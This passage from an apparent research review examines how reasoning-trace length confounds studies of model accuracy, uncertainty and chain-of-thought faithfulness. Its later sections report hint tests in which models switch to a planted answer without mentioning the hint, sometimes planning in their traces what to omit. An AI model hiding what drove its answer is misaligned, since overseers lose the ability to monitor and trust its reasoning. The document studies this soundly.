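Now suppose a token limit cuts off half of the long traces on the hard question, and the grader counts them as wrong. Only 12 of the 80 long traces are now correct, or 15%, compared with 30% of the short ones, so length seems to reduce accuracy even within the hard question. Comparing traces of the same question therefore removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of truncation.

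### Grouping or discarding traces by length

Truncated traces may explain part of a result in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 450 traces per model on MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and sorted each model's traces by length into ten equal groups.

| Model | Accuracy, best group | Accuracy, longest group | Average length, longest group |
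|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4,525 words |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% | 84.4% | 8,898 words |

Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace means the two DeepSeek models are struggling, whereas the other two models routinely write long traces. The token limit is another possible explanation. Accuracy collapsed in the two DeepSeek models, whose longest traces ran to 4,500 to 4,700 words. Mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so those traces could have ended about where a limit of 8,192 tokens would have stopped them. The limit apparently didn't restrict Qwen3's traces in the same way, because an average of 8,898 words can't fit within 8,192 tokens.

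Truncation probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had already fallen to 62.2% in the second-longest group, where traces averaged 2,580 words. Difficulty is a likely reason, since Zhai and colleagues also found that harder problems drew longer traces. Counting how many traces in the longest group stopped at the token limit would show how much of the drop came from truncation.

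Discarding long traces can be misleading too. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.9% when they dropped traces of more than 10,000 words, but fell to 71.9% when they lowered the cut-off to 8,000.

This may not be evidence for an ideal length, because the percentages can't be simple shares of the remaining traces. Lowering the cut-off removed about 340 traces, but the percentages imply that about 450 correct ones disappeared. The researchers may have averaged over problems and given a score of zero to any problem with no traces left. As with finished-only accuracy, the figure can also rise just because hard problems drop out first.

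### Comparing traces of the same question

A standard way to remove the effect of difficulty is to collect several traces per question and subtract each question's averages. Let *L*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the length of trace *j* on question *i*, and let *Y*<sub>*ij*</sub> be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The researcher correlates

*L*<sub>*ij*</sub> − mean(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) with *Y*<sub>*ij*</sub> − mean(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

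A method called question fixed effects compares each trace only with other traces of the same question. In the invented example, it gives a correlation of zero before the token limit applies.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used it on ten models, with 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions. They measured the length of each trace and the share of its text spent reviewing earlier steps. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet map each trace as a set of connected steps and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way.

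All three measures still went with accuracy, though not equally consistently:

- **Length:** shorter traces were more accurate in most models, on both mathematics and science.
- **Review:** traces with less review were more accurate in most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics.
- **Failed steps:** traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more accurate in all ten models, on both subjects.

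The associations were clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

So question difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation. Truncation might explain some of the rest, but Feng and colleagues give no token limit or truncation rate for these traces. Temperature could also contribute, because for every model except Claude, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings between 0.3 and 1.0. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it would produce a negative correlation between length and accuracy within each question.

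A bad start could also explain the association. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses were less accurate even among those to the same problem. It proposes that a model that begins badly writes more as it tries to recover, and often fails anyway. The researchers then had the model continue from the beginnings of existing traces. The longer the beginning, the more often accuracy fell far below what the model achieved by starting afresh. This fits the explanation, although any trace heading for a wrong answer probably becomes harder to rescue as it goes on.

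Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as traces get longer. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy hardly varied with length on questions that Qwen3 models solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer ones. Their method may exaggerate this peak, because it measures each response's length against the average and spread of the correct responses' lengths for the same question. When a question has few correct responses, their lengths are bound to be close to their own average, while wrong responses can be any length.

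### Same plan, different length

A trace can be long because the model tries several approaches or because it describes one approach at length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) isolates the second case. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired traces that followed the same plan, with the longer trace at least 1.5 times as long as the shorter. Software masked the numbers, and a language model then judged whether the plans matched.

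For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the raw correlation between length and correctness was −0.252. Among pairs with the same plan, the difference in accuracy was close to zero for most reasoning models. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Models | Accuracy of longer traces minus shorter traces | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models other than DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
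| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Longer traces also helped some non-reasoning models on GSM8K, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 points for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off. In the extra text, Wang and Reid found that checking was associated with better answers in some groups of models, but elaborating or restating made no difference in any group.

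The drop from −0.252 to about zero is less informative than it looks, because the first figure is a correlation and the second is a difference in accuracy. The pairing also holds both the question and the plan constant, and much of the change may come from the question alone. Comparing traces of the same question with different plans would show how much the plan adds.

Matching on the plan probably also excludes many traces in which the model gave up on one approach and tried another, and these may be the long traces with the most errors. The study is therefore good evidence that wordiness does little harm, but it is weak evidence about the effect of repeated attempts.

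### Stopping two runs at the same point

All of these designs compare finished traces of different lengths. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) instead compared two runs on the same question after the same number of tokens, which they call a matched horizon. If a run hadn't finished by then, they stopped it and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

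They first used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They noted how many tokens a low- or medium-effort run took to finish, then checked the high-effort run after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

Lower effort's advantage at a fixed 512 tokens doesn't mean that high effort produces worse reasoning. Most of that advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and mixed. High effort could also be more accurate if it had enough tokens to finish.

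Comparing only unfinished runs is also a problem, because the questions that still have them are not typical. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA-Diamond were unfinished.

Carlon and colleagues also used prompts to shorten Qwen3-14B's traces. A prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning made typical traces 12% to 17% shorter, but accuracy at the same token count changed by only −0.9 to +2.0 points. Another prompt asked for concise reasoning and an early answer, and it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was about one point and could have been due to chance. If long reasoning seriously harmed accuracy, shortening it should have helped more.

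### How well length predicts errors

Length can still be a useful warning sign of a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports AUROCs for length of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500, where AUROC is the chance that a random correct response is shorter than a random wrong one.

Researchers disagree about where this signal comes from. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, attribute it to reasoning training. Their AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, which had no such training. The signal remained after they adjusted for problem difficulty and for GRPO training's bias towards longer responses.

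*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found no such divide on MATH-500. The average AUROC was 0.872 for models with thinking on and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training according to the paper, had the highest value. The paper attributes the disagreement to answer format. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where response length varies little. In the newer study, AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice ones.

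Format is a plausible explanation, but the open-ended problems were all mathematics and the multiple-choice questions covered other subjects too, so the effects of format and subject can't be separated in this data. The Gemma result suggests that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. Such training could still strengthen the signal on knowledge questions, as Devic and colleagues found.

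Truncation could inflate these figures. Let *s* be the share of wrong responses that the limit cut off, and let *A* be the AUROC among finished responses. If all truncated responses count as wrong and are longer than every correct one, then

AUROC = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *A*

For Gemma-3-27B on MATH-500, 0.08% of responses hit the token limit and 9.9% were wrong, so *s*, the share of wrong answers that hit the limit, is less than 1%, and truncation can't explain the result. Truncation could have a much larger effect for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. On AIME, 9.2% of its responses hit the limit and 27.8% were wrong. If all the truncated responses counted as wrong, *s* would be about 33%, and the AUROC would be about 0.67 even if length didn't predict which finished responses were wrong.

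Differences in difficulty probably contribute to the high AUROC values on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, but it means the signal depends on the mix of questions. For all eight models, the AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined.

### Predicting an error and causing one

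Feng and colleagues also used length to choose between answers. They generated 64 traces for each question and kept the answer from the shortest one. For most models, this was more accurate on AIME 2025 than choosing at random. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction worked better still, with gains of about 5 to 13 points.

We disagree with their description of this as causal evidence, because selection changes which answer the researcher keeps but doesn't change the traces. Selection would work just as well if a bad start caused both the extra length and the error.

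On another set of mathematics problems, choosing the shortest trace reduced the accuracy of Qwen models to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the problems in training, but we would expect that to make short answers right more often. Another possible cause is that the shortest traces were empty or broken.

To find out whether part of a trace causes errors, researchers have to change that part. Feng and colleagues did this with 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace off after a failed attempt and had the model continue with the attempt either kept or deleted. Deleting it raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the last failed attempt raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8%.

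This is much better evidence of harm, but the harm may come from the content of the failed attempt rather than its length. The researchers also chose traces that had gone wrong, so deleting almost any part of them might have helped. Deleting an equally long passage of ordinary reasoning would be a useful comparison.

Wang and Reid tested length more directly by padding short worked solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between -2.5 and +4.9 points. In every model, accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a fuller explanation of similar length than with the padded solution.

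More reasoning can improve answers even when longer traces are more often wrong. When Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B's traces on MMLU-Pro at different points, accuracy rose from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Full traces reached 76.8%. The later tokens added little on average but showed no sign of doing harm.

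## Trace features that partly measure length

Trace length predicts wrong answers, so any feature that rises or falls with length will tend to predict them too. A researcher might find that wrong traces contain more expressions of doubt, or that a model's internal states follow a more winding path on hard problems, but both findings may only reflect differences in length.

### How a feature picks up length

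Counts are the simplest case. If a model writes "wait" twice per 1,000 tokens on every problem, a 1,000-token trace will contain about two and a 10,000-token trace about 20. Dividing by length fixes this if the rate is constant.

Labels that record only whether something occurs are harder to correct for length. Suppose a model questions its own method at random, once every 2,000 tokens on average. The chance that a trace of *N* tokens contains at least one such moment is 1 − e<sup>−*N*/2,000</sup>, which is 22% at 500 tokens, 63% at 2,000 and 98% at 8,000. Because the label depends heavily on length among short traces but barely among long ones, neither dividing by length nor subtracting a linear trend removes the effect.

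Short traces have noisier averages than long ones, even though averages are already divided by length. If the token scores are independent, the spread of their average over *N* tokens shrinks as 1/√*N*, so averages over 100 tokens vary ten times as much as averages over 10,000. The highest and lowest averages in a data set will then come mostly from short traces. Maximum values tend to rise with length because a longer trace has more chances to contain an extreme token, while the share of distinct words tends to fall because common words keep recurring.

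### Why a longer path looks less direct

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and follow the point as the model writes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* uses two main measures of this path:

- **Directness** is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. It is 1 for a straight path and near 0 for one that ends close to where it began.
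- **Curvature variability** is the standard deviation of how sharply the path bends, measured at each set of three consecutive points.

Directness falls with length even if nothing else about the path changes. In a random walk of *N* steps, each one unit long and in an unrelated direction, the path length is *N*. The squared distance from start to finish is the sum of the squared step lengths, which is *N*, plus terms for how closely each pair of steps aligns. Those terms average zero because the directions are unrelated. The typical distance is therefore about √*N*, and directness is about √*N*/*N*, or 1/√*N*.

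Hidden states might jump around within one region instead of drifting away from it as a random walk does. The distance from the first state to the last would then be about the same as the distance between neighbouring states, and directness would be about 1/*N*.

| Steps | Directness, random walk | Directness, jumps within one region |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
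| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

In either case, a model that takes more steps on hard problems will seem to follow a less direct path on them.

### Four corrections for length

The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They recorded hidden states every ten tokens and estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

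Their main correction is residualisation. For each model and layer, they fitted a line that predicts a problem's directness from the length of its traces,

*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a* + *b* log *N*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

and kept only the remainder, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is positive if the path was more direct than its length would suggest. They then correlated the remainder with difficulty. These are the median rank correlations:

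| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction for length, the correlation between difficulty and path directness on programming problems was −0.73 for reasoning models. After the correction, all six reasoning models had positive correlations, so harder programming problems went with more direct paths than length would predict. On mathematics, almost no correlation remained. On satisfiability, the two kinds of model looked the same.

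How much we can trust the programming result depends on the correction for length. The researchers tried three other corrections. The first replaces log *N* with 1/√*N*, the random-walk formula. The second fits log *D* against log *N*, which allows directness to fall as any power of length. The third compares only problems with traces of similar length, so it needs no formula.

For directness, the results of the 1/√*N* method had a rank correlation of +0.96 with those of the main method, compared with about zero for the log-log method and −0.62 for the similar-length method. The close agreement between the main and 1/√*N* methods isn't very reassuring, because log *N* and 1/√*N* are nearly linear functions of each other over a moderate range of lengths. If directness falls as 1/*N*, both methods fit a straight line to a curve and make the shortest and longest traces look too direct. The paper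 checks that little correlation remains between corrected directness and length, but a U-shaped error could pass that check.

The researchers report that reasoning models stayed ahead of ordinary ones on programming under all four methods, though by varying amounts. They describe curvature variability as more stable, which is true of how it ranks the results. But its median correlation with difficulty for reasoning models on programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods, and −0.02 is effectively no correlation. Comparing only traces of similar length may weaken a real effect, since such traces also tend to come from problems of similar difficulty.

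In reasoning models, the median correlation for directness also depended on correctness. It was +0.40 among correct programming traces but only +0.10 among incorrect ones. We think the study shows convincingly that raw directness mostly measures length. It gives weaker evidence that reasoning training changes the path itself.

The programming result was already visible in the first tenth of each trace, but length could still affect it, because a tenth of a long trace is longer than a tenth of a short one. Taking the same number of tokens from every trace would give every path the same number of steps, so researchers wouldn't have to guess how directness depends on length.

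### Scoring the elements of reasoning

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to score traces for 28 elements of reasoning, such as logical coherence, verification and self-awareness. Each element scored 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present. For one comparison, people thought aloud while solving 30 problems, and 15 models solved the same ones. The median trace was 326 words for people and 475 for models. Longer traces tended to have higher total scores, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for people and 0.76 for models.

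To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median. They used logarithms because a score can't exceed 2, and because in human traces each doubling of length added a similar amount to the total. Log length also explained 58% of the variation among models, while raw length explained 6%.

The logarithm fits the data well, but multiplying by this ratio is correct only if the total is proportional to log length. Suppose the total is 10 at 100 words and gains 5 with every doubling, so it reaches 20 at 400 words. The logarithm of 400 is only 1.3 times the logarithm of 100, so the corrected total is 54% higher for the longer trace. Subtracting a fitted line would remove this trend. For an element that nearly always scores 2, the correction is too large and lowers a longer trace's score just because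 it is longer.

At typical lengths, the correction changes scores by only a few per cent, so it barely affects the largest gaps between people and models, such as 1.09 against 1.82 for putting steps in order. Those gaps seem too big for a moderate difference in length to explain. After the correction, 25 of the 28 elements were still more common in model traces.

We are less sure about the comparison between correct and incorrect human traces. Correct traces scored 1.81 on logical coherence, compared with 1.02 for incorrect ones. On a set of visual puzzles, Wang found that people's failed attempts were shorter than successful attempts at the same puzzle. If the same is true here, an incomplete correction for length would make correct traces look richer than they are.

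Li and colleagues also calculated each element's share of the total, intending this to be independent of length. But shares change with length once some elements reach their maximum score. A coherence score of 2 is 20% of a total of 10 but 8% of a total of 25, although the second trace is no less coherent.

Shares can also mislead when length isn't the issue. In people's traces, the length-corrected scores for the five elements that cover monitoring and controlling their own reasoning add up to 3.44 in incorrect traces and 3.72 in correct ones. Yet this group makes up a larger share of the total in incorrect traces (25%) than in correct ones (17%), because the scores for most other elements fall further.

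### Hedging, repetition and self-correction

Wang used a regression to compare the wording of correct and incorrect model traces, controlling for the logarithm of trace length, the model and the problem. Hedging was already measured per 1,000 characters, so the length term adjusted only for any effect of length that remained after that division.

On the visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "actually", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On a set of relational reasoning problems, the repetition rate for five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces. So these differences aren't just due to wrong traces being longer, unless the single term used to correct for length was too simple.

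Neither result clearly held on both tasks. The estimate for hedging on the relational problems had the same direction as on the visual puzzles but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Repetition on the visual puzzles was slightly lower in wrong traces, which could be chance. Self-correction phrases made no clear difference on either task. Each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, so the repetition result is based on few wrong traces.

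Reasoning training also makes some behaviours more common without making them good signs. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, and ordinary models did so in 3% to 15%. Reasoning models also tested hypotheses and acknowledged uncertainty much more often.

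Longer traces could produce part of this increase. A behaviour that appears in 10% of short responses would appear in 65% of responses ten times as long if its underlying rate stayed the same. Planning hardly increased on two of the text benchmarks, but it had little room to increase because it was already present in 84% to 92% of ordinary models' responses there.

Nyandwi and colleagues then measured how much more accurate responses were when a behaviour was present. They did this across all the text questions, and also for Qwen3-4B with thinking on, using eight traces per question for 250 MATH-500 problems:

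| Behaviour | Accuracy difference, all text responses | Accuracy difference, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 points | +0.6 points |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Well-calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Acknowledging uncertainty was associated with lower success across all questions but made no difference when traces for the same question were compared, so it probably marks hard questions more than bad reasoning. It is the best example of a behaviour that training amplifies even though it doesn't predict success. Self-correction is a poor example because, on the same question, it was associated with almost as large a gain as well-calibrated confidence, which the study presents as one of the best predictors.

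The calibration figures are also hard to trust because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled each response. A judge that knows an answer is wrong may be more likely to call the model overconfident. Overall accuracy was 99.6% when the judge found the confidence well calibrated and 20.0% when it didn't, and we doubt the gap would be as large if the judge hadn't seen the answer.

### Uncertainty scores

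Some researchers estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so it shrinks with every token. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, a ten-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response 0.003%, though the model was equally certain of each token.

Averaging over tokens removes this effect but may leave others. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that even perplexity, which is based on an average, correlated strongly with length in machine translation. To correct for this, it estimates how the score changes with length and removes that trend, much as residualisation does. The corrected scores identified poor translations better. On summaries and mathematics problems, where quality itself varies with length, the corrected scores still varied with length in a similar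 way to quality.

The grader can have the same length bias as the score being evaluated. *U-Space* cites work by Santilli and colleagues (2025) showing that this distorts evaluations. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on both short and long responses, but the grader wrongly rejects some long ones, so only 50% of the long responses count as correct. On an equal mix of short and long responses, a score that calls every long response uncertain would then have an AUROC of about 0.60, even though it contains no information about the real errors.

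*U-Space* measures how much scores including entropy, TokUR and U-Lens depend on length. The researchers sorted the responses of three reasoning models into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. They excluded truncated responses. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. TokUR estimates uncertainty by slightly altering the model's weights and running it again. U-Lens, the researchers' own score, multiplies average entropy by a measure of how strongly the hidden state at the end of the trace points towards words expressing doubt.

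| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR does better than average entropy across all responses but worse when the comparison is limited to responses of similar length, so much of its apparent advantage came from length. Maximum entropy's performance drops more than average entropy's under this restriction, as we would expect, because maximum entropy tends to rise in longer traces.

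The second column shows whether a score adds anything to a token count, but it can overcorrect for length. If being unsure makes a model write more, length is a mediator, and comparing only responses of similar length removes some of the real signal along with the bias.

### Lengthening a trace without changing the answer

Neither grouping traces by length nor regression can fully separate length from factors that vary with it, such as difficulty. Both methods compare different traces, and a regression can adjust for those factors only if the researcher has measured them and correctly assumed how each affects the score.

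*U-Space* therefore includes an experiment that adds irrelevant text, such as counting, to a trace while keeping the question and answer the same. The added text doesn't make the question harder or the answer more likely to be wrong. If it changes the uncertainty score, the score depends on something other than the chance of an error. The experiment doesn't require a formula for the relationship between score and length.

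When a researcher tests a feature for length bias by adding filler to a trace, the result depends on what the filler contains. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the researcher adds 1,000 tokens of counting, which is so predictable that its entropy is close to zero. The average falls to 0.25, while the total stays at about 500. From this test alone, the researcher would conclude that length badly biases the average but not the total, although in ordinary traces the total is the one that grows with length. Repeating the test with less predictable filler would show which changes come from length and which from the counting.

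Such an experiment is also informative only if it changes little else. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases associated with high confidence. They rescaled the phrase counts so that doubling every count in a trace would make no difference, then told models either to avoid the top phrases or to use them. Telling models to avoid the phrases reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in six of seven models, but telling them to use the phrases also reduced it in five. If the phrases were responsible, we would expect opposite instructions to have opposite effects. The instructions may have changed how the models reasoned or how much they wrote, a problem that adding filler to a finished trace avoids.

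## Whether a trace mentions the hint that changed the answer

Hint tests of faithfulness label each trace by whether it mentions a planted hint. This label, like those for self-correction and other behaviours, can depend on the length of the trace.

### How the test works

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher assumes the hint caused the switch and checks whether the trace mentions it. The mention rate is the share of switched responses whose traces mention the hint.

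*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview is asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model normally gives the correct answer, Mississippian. The researchers then told it that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. In one response, it found Mississippian the better fit but decided to respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserted that the Hohokam built the mounds and never mentioned the professor.

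The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later repeated the Claude test and got the same result within the margin of error.

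### Do reasoning models mention hints because they write more?

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. When the prompt contained the professor hint, the reasoning models mentioned it at much higher rates, but their responses were also two to four times as long.

We can estimate how much of the difference length would explain by assuming that a model is equally likely to mention the hint at any point in its response. If a fraction *p* of its responses mention the hint, then a fraction 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup> of responses *r* times as long would mention it. The fourth column applies this formula to each ordinary model's mention rate.

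| Family | Median characters, ordinary and reasoning | Mention rate, ordinary | Expected from length alone | Mention rate, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,619 and 3,394 | 7% | 13% | 59% |
| Qwen | 1,748 and 4,689 | 5% | 14% | 47% |
| Gemini | 1,746 and 7,577 | 13% | 45% | 68% |

Trace length would explain little of the difference for DeepSeek and Qwen but more than half of it for Gemini. This is only a rough guide, because models don't mention hints at random points. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, open reasoning models almost always begin by summarising the prompt and regularly mention the hint there, so a trace doesn't need to be long to include it.

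A model that writes a lot might also credit the professor even when the hint made no difference. To check, Chua and Evans measured precision, the share of responses crediting the hint in which the answer had switched. It was 63% for DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for the Gemini reasoning model. They then combined precision with the mention rate in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Reasoning models outscored their non-reasoning counterparts by 61 to 12 for DeepSeek, 55 to 10 for Qwen and 36 to 22 for Gemini. Gemini is again the family where verbosity could explain most of the difference.

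The kind of hint can affect whether a model mentions it far more than response length does. In another test, Chua and Evans inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the inserted answer only 6% of the time, though its responses, at 3,077 characters, were almost as long as with the professor hint.

### Are traces that hide the hint longer or shorter?

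Chua and Evans also compared responses to the same question. They sampled each reasoning model ten times and looked for questions where it gave the hinted answer in several responses but mentioned the hint in only some of them. The shorter response was the one that didn't mention the hint 69% of the time for Gemini, 82% for Qwen and 73% for DeepSeek. If length and mentions were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%.

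This comparison holds the model, question, hint and answer constant, so it is good evidence that responses that mention the hint tend to be longer. It doesn't show that extra room leads to more mentions, because the mention itself adds length and may come with several sentences resolving a conflict between the professor's view and the model's own reasoning.

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that traces that left out the hint were longer than traces that mentioned it. If their result is right, a lack of room alone can't explain the low mention rates.

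Both findings can be true. Chen and colleagues compared traces across many questions, so difficulty may be a confounder. If models mention hints less often on harder questions, which tend to produce longer traces, the traces without a mention can be longer on average even if mentioning the hint lengthens the trace on every question. A model that doesn't mention the hint may also need a longer argument to reach the hinted answer.

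Switches that the hint didn't cause could add to this pattern. In Chua and Evans's study, adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question" changed 1% to 4% of answers. When a hint points to the correct answer, a model may also switch because it solves the problem on the second try. A 2026 replication of the Anthropic test gave models more attempts, without a hint, at questions they had first got wrong, and the models solved about 41% of these questions at least once. Traces like these may be long because the question is hard, and they don't mention the hint's influence because there was none. Chen and colleagues adjusted their overall mention rate for chance switches, but that adjustment can't be used to decide which traces to remove from a comparison of lengths.

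Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either. Young tested 12 open models and found no consistent relationship between length and mention rate:

| Model | Median trace, tokens | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |

These models differ in many ways besides length, which could easily hide a real effect within each model. Mention rates also depend heavily on the wording of the hint and on the judge model. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and says the likely reasons are more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. In the 2026 replication, using Claude 3 Opus as the judge produced far fewer mentions than using Claude Opus 4.8 on the same DeepSeek-R1 traces.

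### When the response or the judge's copy is cut short

If a token limit stops a response in a hint test before the answer, researchers can't tell whether the model switched answers, so they usually drop the case. If the limit stops the response during the answer, the case may stay in the data even though the cutoff removed a later mention of the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found signs of the second problem. It searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 55.4% had such words in the trace but not in the answer. About 6.5% of the responses had hit a token limit, and the pattern appeared in 65.6% of these, compared with 47.4% of the others.

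Truncation can't explain much of the overall result. If the truncated responses had shown the pattern at the same rate as the others, the total would fall by about one percentage point. The two rates average 48.6% rather than 55.4%, so the reported figures aren't quite consistent. For Step-3.5-Flash, 27% of responses hit the limit and 94.7% showed the pattern. Even if every truncated response had gone on to mention the hint in its answer, the rate would still be at least 67%.

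The length of the answers is a bigger problem. Young interprets the pattern as models leaving out of their answers what they acknowledge in their traces. But the prompt told models to select exactly one option, and many of these answers were a single letter, which left no room to mention the hint. Some omissions do look deliberate, since GPT-OSS-120B's traces sometimes included plans for what to leave out, but the 55.4% figure also counts answers that were merely brief.

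Keyword searches are also more likely to match long texts. Young's list included "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could appear in a long trace about almost any subject. A trace can therefore count as acknowledging a hint it never mentions.

Shortening what the judge reads has the opposite effect. In *Lie to Me*, one of Young's two scoring methods searched for telltale phrases, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The panel received only 4,000 characters of each trace, perhaps 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3-7B-Think's median trace was almost four times that long. The panel had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and the evidence for that often comes near the end. If the panel saw the beginning, it would catch a hint repeated in the opening summary but miss a later decision to follow it. Long traces would then look less faithful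 because the judges had read a smaller share of them.

### Hints that take reasoning to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that there is little reason to expect a model to mention a hint like "the answer is A", because the model can understand it without writing anything down. The researchers therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty, some of which required calculations or solving a puzzle. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

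METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the trace to mention the hint, and models often failed it even when the hint was complex. The relaxed one also accepted traces that showed every major step of working the hint out. Among 21,272 traces where the model needed written reasoning to use the hint, only three plausibly failed the relaxed test. Models usually ignored the hints, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them use the hints more often. One reason for caution is that this prompt may also have made the models more open about using them.

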